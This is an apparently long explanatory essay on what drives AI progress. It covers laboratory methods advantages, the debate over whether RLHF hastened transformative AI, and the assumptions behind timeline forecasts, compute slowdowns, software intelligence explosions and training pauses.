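|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Methods shared across the field | +0.7 |
| OpenAI's methods compared with Meta's | +0.3 |
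| Features of the individual models | −1.3 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 |

In the regression, ten times the compute adds 0.79, so OpenAI's advantage of roughly 0.3 is equivalent to about 2.2 times as much compute. Training compute grows by that factor in six or seven months. This is a reasonable first guess at the value of a leading laboratory's private methods, but it is very uncertain because the standard error on OpenAI's effect alone is 0.69.

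The study's compute figure for GPT-4.5, an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, is probably also too high. Epoch AI's highest estimates of the chips and training time, with H100 chips at 40 per cent of their top speed, give only about 6 × 10²⁶. With the regression otherwise unchanged, that correction would move about 0.7 of the 2.9 from compute to the methods of OpenAI or of this model. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the models whose compute came from this source, and scale still dominated at the frontier. Their data end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, so they can't show how much OpenAI's lead in reasoning mattered. The regression also gives each developer one fixed effect for the whole period, so it can't measure how quickly an advantage fades.

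### The early bet on scaling

One person or laboratory is most likely to have had a large effect through a decision that few others were about to make. The usual example is OpenAI's early decision to spend heavily on ever larger language models. Google researchers had invented the Transformer, and Google had the chips, but it chose at first not to scale up language models aggressively. Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI at the time, counts that choice among the many things that shaped AI investment, in the discussion below *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023). Few organisations could afford to try scaling, and fewer expected it to work. In Clancy's terms, it looked much more important in retrospect than in prospect.

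However, a late start would delay transformative AI by less than the start itself was delayed. Suppose transformative AI needs a thousandfold increase in training compute, which takes five years at fourfold growth a year (invented figures), and everyone starts two years later. Over those two years, chips improve by about 1.3-fold a year for the same money, so the first large training run can be 1.7 times bigger. That reduces the delay from 24 months to between 19 and 20. The late starters would also be spending little at first, so they would have more room to increase their spending. If they scaled up training compute sixfold a year instead of fourfold, the delay would shrink to seven months.

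Seven months is still a huge effect for a decision by a small group of people, thousands of times the effect of an ordinary researcher in the first calculation. The weak point is the two-year figure, because Google or another laboratory might have tried the same thing within months, and nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI hadn't tried it.

### Lasting gains and early ones

When transformative AI arrives depends more on whether rivals would have matched an advance than on how big the advance was. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year and a laboratory finds a method that doubles it. If nobody else would ever have found the method, it brings every later milestone forward by log 2 / log 10 years, or 3.6 months. If a rival would have found it six months later, the doubling would have been in place long before transformative AI anyway, so the date moves only because of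 any extra progress the field made during those six months. If progress was 10 per cent faster in that period, transformative AI arrives 18 days sooner.

Laboratories' internal records might separate these cases, which release dates can't do. Dated research plans and experiment logs would show whether rivals were working on a method before the leader revealed it. If several rivals had run promising tests of reasoning training before September 2024, OpenAI probably brought the method forward by only months, but if they all started afterwards, the effect could be much larger. Methods that a company keeps secret are also informative, because rivals have to find them without help.

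The isolation of Soviet and American mathematicians from each other during the Cold War offers a similar test on a larger scale. Clancy describes how the two groups developed different fields. One American had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on problems of that kind. This is an anecdote, but it shows that even a large and talented community can leave useful work undone for decades.

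### Did RLHF bring the date forward?

Safety researchers face the question of individual impact when their work also makes AI more useful. The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Christiano helped develop RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 as a first step towards controlling more powerful systems. Critics argue that it made chatbots profitable and so hastened dangerous capabilities.

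In his 2023 post, Christiano replied that RLHF mattered little commercially at that point. He argued that training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF themselves once they needed it. In a footnote, he "wildly" guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had put him among the 100 people who had accelerated AI the most, but not the top ten. He estimated that he had sped up AI by a few tenths of a per cent over the period, and perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. The two estimates are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is 4.4 days. They imply that he had about a hundred times as much influence as a researcher in the first calculation, which treated all researchers as equal.

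Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought this far too low. He saw RLHF as the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and no company except Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded, had built its own version in the meantime. He estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to AI investment. Christiano thought it mattered much more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with its users and made it easy for many more people to try, and that the public hadn't noticed how good language models had already become. He thought the public would probably have noticed anyway when GPT-4 was released.

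Christiano's and Habryka's estimates of the effect of ChatGPT's release ended up closer than their argument suggests. Christiano estimated that powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later without the release, and Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, so his figures imply at least four to eight weeks for RLHF itself.

Much of the gap depends on how long the extra money lasted and where it went. Habryka guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was 2 to 5 per cent of it. If progress were proportional to investment, that increase would save 1 to 3 weeks over one year, or 5 to 13 weeks over five. Christiano's figure for a single year, which allows for diminishing returns, was under a week. Habryka thought this money would go much more directly into building AGI than most AI investment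 does, and he worried about a race between Google and Microsoft.

Christiano objected that if every product and decision got this much credit, the effects would add up to far more than the whole. But counterfactual effects can add up to more than the whole. If a company needs both of its founders, each can truthfully claim all of its impact, and the two claims sum to 200 per cent. The objection is better as a warning against adding up the weeks claimed for RLHF, ChatGPT, the chips and the founding of OpenAI, because the total would count the same acceleration several times.

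The technical evidence was thin. The closest comparison was between two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, trained by imitation of highly rated answers, and text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF. Christiano saw only a modest difference between them, but their training data may also have differed. Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which behaved so badly that he called it economically unviable. It had apparently been trained without RLHF, though that was an outsider's guess, and Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained it poorly.

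In the replies to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, another commenter questioned whether Christiano's position was consistent. The commenter argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, developing it early did neither harm nor good. Christiano answered that in most of science and engineering, people's main effect is to make things happen sooner. His position is consistent if the early years were useful for safety but came before RLHF affected revenue. Safety researchers could then start on the next problem sooner, while RLHF would begin to affect revenue at almost the same time as it would have otherwise.

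He conceded that this hadn't gone to plan, since most of the follow-up safety methods didn't work well on models of GPT-3's size and he had misjudged the scale they needed by about two orders of magnitude. Researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something else. These points mainly weaken the case that the work was beneficial, and do less to show that it was harmful. It seems plausible that RLHF brought transformative AI forward by a few days to a few weeks. Higher estimates require both that imitation would have made a much worse product and that no other company would have filled the gap within a year or so.

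## How do forecasts of transformative AI depend on what drives progress?

To work out how many days a decision saved, a forecaster needs a date for transformative AI and a rule for how progress responds to effort. Most quantitative forecasts base the date on estimates of how much effective compute transformative AI requires and how fast effective compute grows. Research effort affects the growth estimate, mainly through its software component.

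### From a trend to an investment decision

In her 2020 report on biological anchors, Ajeya Cotra based the requirement on the compute needed to train something like the human brain, as the AI Futures Project explains. Software progress in such a forecast follows the calendar:

years to the goal = ln(gain required) / [ln(yearly growth in training compute) + ln(yearly gain from software)].

Suppose, hypothetically, that the goal requires a millionfold combined gain from training compute and software, and that compute grows fourfold a year. The goal is 6.6 years away if software improves twofold a year and 3.7 years away if it improves tenfold. The forecast date therefore depends heavily on the rate of software progress, but the formula doesn't include any effect of researchers on that rate.

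Cotra underestimated software progress partly because she deliberately lowered her figure, and the underestimate helped make her median forecast of 2050 too late. Anson Ho notes in his essay for Epoch AI that she lowered it partly because progress on benchmarks may overstate progress on real work.

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) kept the brain-based requirement but made software efficiency depend on research. He divided software and hardware research into many tasks and estimated the increase in effective compute AI would need to go from doing 20 per cent of them to doing all of them. Research effort depends on the share of tasks automated, the compute for running AI workers and the compute for experiments, and a version of the Jones model converts that effort into efficiency. In this model, extra effort and partial automation both bring the date forward.

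Newer data on compute and algorithms moved the model's date for AGI about a decade earlier, from 2040 with Davidson's original settings to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The gap between Cotra's 2050 and Davidson's 2040 doesn't isolate the effect of treating effort differently, because Davidson changed other things too.

*GATE*, Epoch AI's 2025 model, calculates research effort as an output. A hypothetical planner divides the whole economy's spending among chips, research and everything else to maximize the value of consumption over time. If research yields higher returns, the planner spends more on it and AI improves sooner. A planner who doubts that more compute will automate more work invests less, which delays automation. With median settings, the model projects AGI in 2034. However, it leaves out data and assumes that an efficiency gain is equally large at every scale of compute.

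### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model extrapolates METR's time horizons, instead of using a comparison with the brain, to estimate the effective compute needed for an "automated coder", an AI system that can replace a leading company's entire coding staff. In the model, labour affects software progress in two ways. Better coding lets a company run experiments faster, and better "research taste" (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them) produces more progress from each experiment. As compute for experiments runs short, better coding helps less, but better taste remains valuable because it saves compute.

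The project's corrections show how much assumptions about effort can change a forecast. Its April 2025 model gave January 2027 for a "superhuman coder", a somewhat more demanding milestone. Its December 2025 model gave December 2031.

| Change to the model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated | About 2 years later |
| Compute and staff grow more slowly | About 1 year later |
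| Software progress needs experimental compute as well as labour | About 1 year later |
| Other updated estimates, mostly about time horizons | About 1 year later |

Part of the first change corrected a mistake. In the old model, AI that permanently doubled research effort also permanently doubled the growth rate of software efficiency. If efficiency normally triples every year, it would rise 729-fold in three years instead of 27-fold, putting the company three years ahead. In the Jones model with r and λ both equal to 1, doubling research effort puts the company only about seven months ahead, because easy improvements run out sooner.

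Assumptions unrelated to research effort matter just as much. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's authors, assumes that each doubling of the time horizon takes less effective compute than the last, because AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length. Replacing that assumption with a plain exponential moves his forecast for an automated coder from 2029 to 2034. If the horizon doubles every four months, as it seemed to in 2025, the plain exponential gives 2030.

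He has since moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the project shortened its forecasts slightly again in its next update. These dates are less precise than they look, because many of the model's 33 parameters are guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters and gives a median of late 2032 for automating more than 99 per cent of AI research and development. That forecast assumes that compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates, but not that AI has superhuman research taste.

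### If computing power grows more slowly

None of these trends can be extended safely if companies stop buying chips at the current pace. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated the delay by assuming that software progress depends on experimental compute alone. Their model then gives

growth in time horizon = ε × (growth in training compute + r × growth in experimental compute),

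where ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by one per cent and software stays the same. They estimate ε at about 0.45. If training and experimental compute always grow at the same rate, halving that rate also halves the growth of the time horizon.

They applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, as The Information reported them in September 2025, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. AI then reaches a 50 per cent time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80 per cent horizon of one month seven years later than it would without the slowdown. Higher milestones are delayed more because AI has made less of the progress towards them when the slowdown starts.

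This result depends heavily on the link from experiments to software. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate from the same research that software supplied 46 per cent of past growth in time horizons. If software instead improved at a fixed rate over time, regardless of experiments, halving the growth of compute would affect only the other 54 per cent, and time horizons would grow 27 per cent more slowly rather than 50 per cent.

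Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference to its results. Whitfill and colleagues gave labour a weight of about two thirds in research effort and still found that halving compute growth would slow the time horizon's growth by about 45 per cent. Labour has a large marginal effect in that version, but it contributed little of the growth because they assumed that OpenAI's staff grew only 1.6-fold a year.

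They tested part of the model on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Software is nearly constant within each family, so differences in time horizon mostly reflect training compute. A single value of ε fitted both families fairly well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, though the gains seemed to level off in the largest models. If the gains do level off, delays get longer, and a one-week horizon would arrive seven years late instead of two. The test can't show whether software progress depends on experiments, because it holds software fixed.

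The calendar dates are also outdated, because the baseline uses the seven-month doubling time for 2019 to 2025 and time horizons have grown faster since 2024. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) tentatively extend the faster trend and get time horizons of several months by mid-2028. The size of the delay is more useful than the year 2033, but it holds only if AI researchers can't make up for the missing chips.

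### Could software progress accelerate on its own?

A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration that happens while the supply of chips is fixed. Eth and Davidson argue that one is plausible in their 2025 Forethought report. Soon after AI can do all the research, a company could run far more AI researchers than it has human ones, so progress would speed up at once. Progress would then keep accelerating as long as r stayed above 1.

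They expect two obstacles: compute for experiments will be scarce, and training runs will take months. Neither seems decisive to them, because more efficient algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments and training. A company could also keep improving an existing model instead of training each new one from scratch.

Davidson and Tom Houlden extended the argument in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Tadepalli reports that their central estimate of r is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They start from the fall in compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, adjust for new abilities, and express the result as a number of parallel workers. The AI Futures Project objects that research taste is a more natural measure, since many mediocre researchers may not add up to one excellent one.

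Chan and colleagues give a rough idea of the size of an AI workforce. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and AI agents use about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a person a working day, so

10¹³ / 500,000 = 20 million researchers.

They allow for a tenfold error in either direction and assume that AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

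They also calculate how quickly progress could accelerate. Averages from three fields of AI research give a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of software efficiency then takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast as today after about 17 months, provided r stays the same and nothing else slows it.

A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it means ten times as many researchers would make progress 25 times as fast. Duplicated work should keep λ below 1. The following recalculation keeps r at 1.4 and changes only λ.

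| λ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 76% | 17 months |
| 1 | 82% | 23 months |
| 0.5 | 91% | 44 months |

The acceleration can therefore take several years even if r is above 1. With the published values, the same formula also gives infinite efficiency after about 19 months. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such models break down at the extreme and that r would probably be lower if compute stopped growing.

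### Reasons for doubt

Ho questions what the estimates of r measure. His higher estimate of the rate of software progress raises r, which makes an explosion look more likely. But automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips would lose the gains that come from using scale-dependent ideas in ever larger training runs.

After weighing the two corrections, Ho considers an explosion less likely than he did before. It could still happen if AI researchers found ideas that work well without larger training runs, or if they could keep building better training environments. Ho asks why people haven't already found such ideas if they are easy to find, though people had little reason to look while training runs were growing. He puts the chance of software efficiency rising 100,000-fold in a single year at about 15 per cent, but that is a much more extreme outcome than an r slightly above 1.

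The AI Futures Project also doubts that better research taste alone would typically make progress accelerate. In its model with median settings, each doubling of the speed-up from AI would then take 20 per cent longer than the one before. Progress would accelerate in 38 per cent of simulations. In practice, the project expects more chips and better coding to help as well.

Tadepalli argues that a single r hides two separate conditions. AI must become more efficient, so that the same chips do more research on tasks it can already perform, and it must also become able to perform more of the tasks. If only efficiency improves, people doing the remaining tasks hold everything up. The most research that unlimited AI labour could produce is

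human research alone × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)),

where α is the share of tasks AI can perform and σ is how easily one task can substitute for another. With Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, the limit is about 6 times human research when AI can do half of the tasks and about 370 times when it can do nine tenths. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour is spread over more and more tasks, and research again falls short.

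Each condition is met only if its returns figure exceeds 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the continuous yearly growth rate of efficiency (0.92) by that of research staff (0.86) and gets 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, the figure is 3.45, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

Both conditions held in 49 per cent of simulations. In another 37 per cent, AI could do enough of the tasks but did not become efficient fast enough. Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because the simulations only span the published estimates. They do show that measuring efficiency growth would help most, because an explosion occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

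Efficiency narrowly meets the condition when only staff count as research effort. If including experimental compute meant that effort tripled each year, the figure would be 0.92/1.10, or 0.84, and the condition would fail. For the capability figure, Tadepalli estimates how fast AI takes over research tasks from the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's test suite. This is a weakness because METR chose those tasks to test AI systems, not to represent a laboratory's work.

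The model also leaves out shortages of training and experimental compute, so it does not address Ho's objection. The published evidence makes a self-sustaining loop plausible, but the favourable calculations mostly leave out the bottlenecks that sceptics consider most important. When Cunningham and colleagues calibrated the loop using reported productivity gains, they found it too weak to sustain itself in mid-2026.

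### What forecasters expected

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of forecasting on general questions, about a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute. This meant that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. For example, if it had been growing 12-fold a year, it would need to grow 1,728-fold a year.

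The median probability of an acceleration was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters. Both groups thought improvements after pre-training were the most likely source of one and that a surge in physical compute was unlikely. When asked to suppose that AI outperformed people on open-ended research projects lasting a month, the superforecasters raised their median to 18 per cent, while the experts raised theirs only to 20.5 per cent. The experts gave an acceleration a probability above 50 per cent only if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers.

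With so few participants, one or two different answers could change these medians noticeably. Newer evidence also suggests that the medians may be too low. Epoch AI's index rose 1.9 times as fast after April 2024 as before, and METR later found that Anthropic's version had sped up by another factor of 1.9. Combined, these give about 3.6 times the pace before April 2024. This evidence doesn't settle the question, which requires two years of such growth, measured in effective compute rather than index points, and the Anthropic figure covers only one company.

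### Three kinds of halt

The disagreement about what drives progress matters most for predicting what would happen if one input stopped growing. As an invented example, suppose that transformative AI is five years away, with training compute growing fourfold a year and software efficiency threefold. Suppose also that research labour and experimental compute both triple each year, and that r and λ are both 1. The table shows how many years away transformative AI would be if one input stayed at today's level while the others kept growing.

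| What drives software progress | Training runs stop growing | Research labour stops growing | Experimental compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passage of time | 11.3 | 5 | 5 |
| Labour only | 11.3 | 7.4 | 5 |
| Labour (one third) and experiments (two thirds) | 11.3 | 5.7 | 6.5 |
| Experiments only | 11.3 | 5 | 7.4 |
| Larger training runs using known methods | Never | 5 | 5 |

A halt to larger training runs causes the longest delay in every row, because training compute then stops growing, whatever happens to software. In the last row, which is an extreme version of Ho's argument, software also stops improving. If AI instead already did all the research, and the values used by Chan and colleagues were correct, software alone would reach the goal in about 19 months, even if training runs grew no larger.

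Freezing the size of training runs could also speed up software progress if researchers learn mainly from tests close to the size of the largest models. Those tests normally need more compute every year, but with the largest size fixed, a growing stock of chips could run more of them. Moving chips from final training runs to these tests would add less, since final runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

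A hiring freeze has a large effect only if labour is the main input, and even then AI agents could replace some of the missing staff. Chan and colleagues write that progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers. They offer no measurement, so they are relying on intuition about how much labour matters, which is the point in dispute. After such a cut, software progress would at first fall to a tenth of its pace if labour were the only input, and to 46 per cent if labour had a weight of one third. It would not change if only experiments mattered.

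A limit on experiments would best distinguish between the rival views, but it would be hard to enforce separately from a limit on training, because testing a new method on a large model is itself a large training run. A rule that capped only the size of runs would let companies run any number of smaller experiments, so it would hinder their research little if small tests predict the results of large ones well.

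Temporary halts usually delay progress by less than their own length. Researchers can keep working on methods during a pause in training, and if new chips keep arriving, the next run can be larger than the one it replaces.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026, but it isn't clear that the pauses have produced any measurement of what drives progress. Public benchmarks could hardly show the effect, because a month without progress would leave Epoch AI's index only about one point lower than it would otherwise be, which is less than the uncertainty about a single model's score. The companies' own records could be more informative if they show how much software efficiency improved during the pauses, while researchers kept working with less compute.
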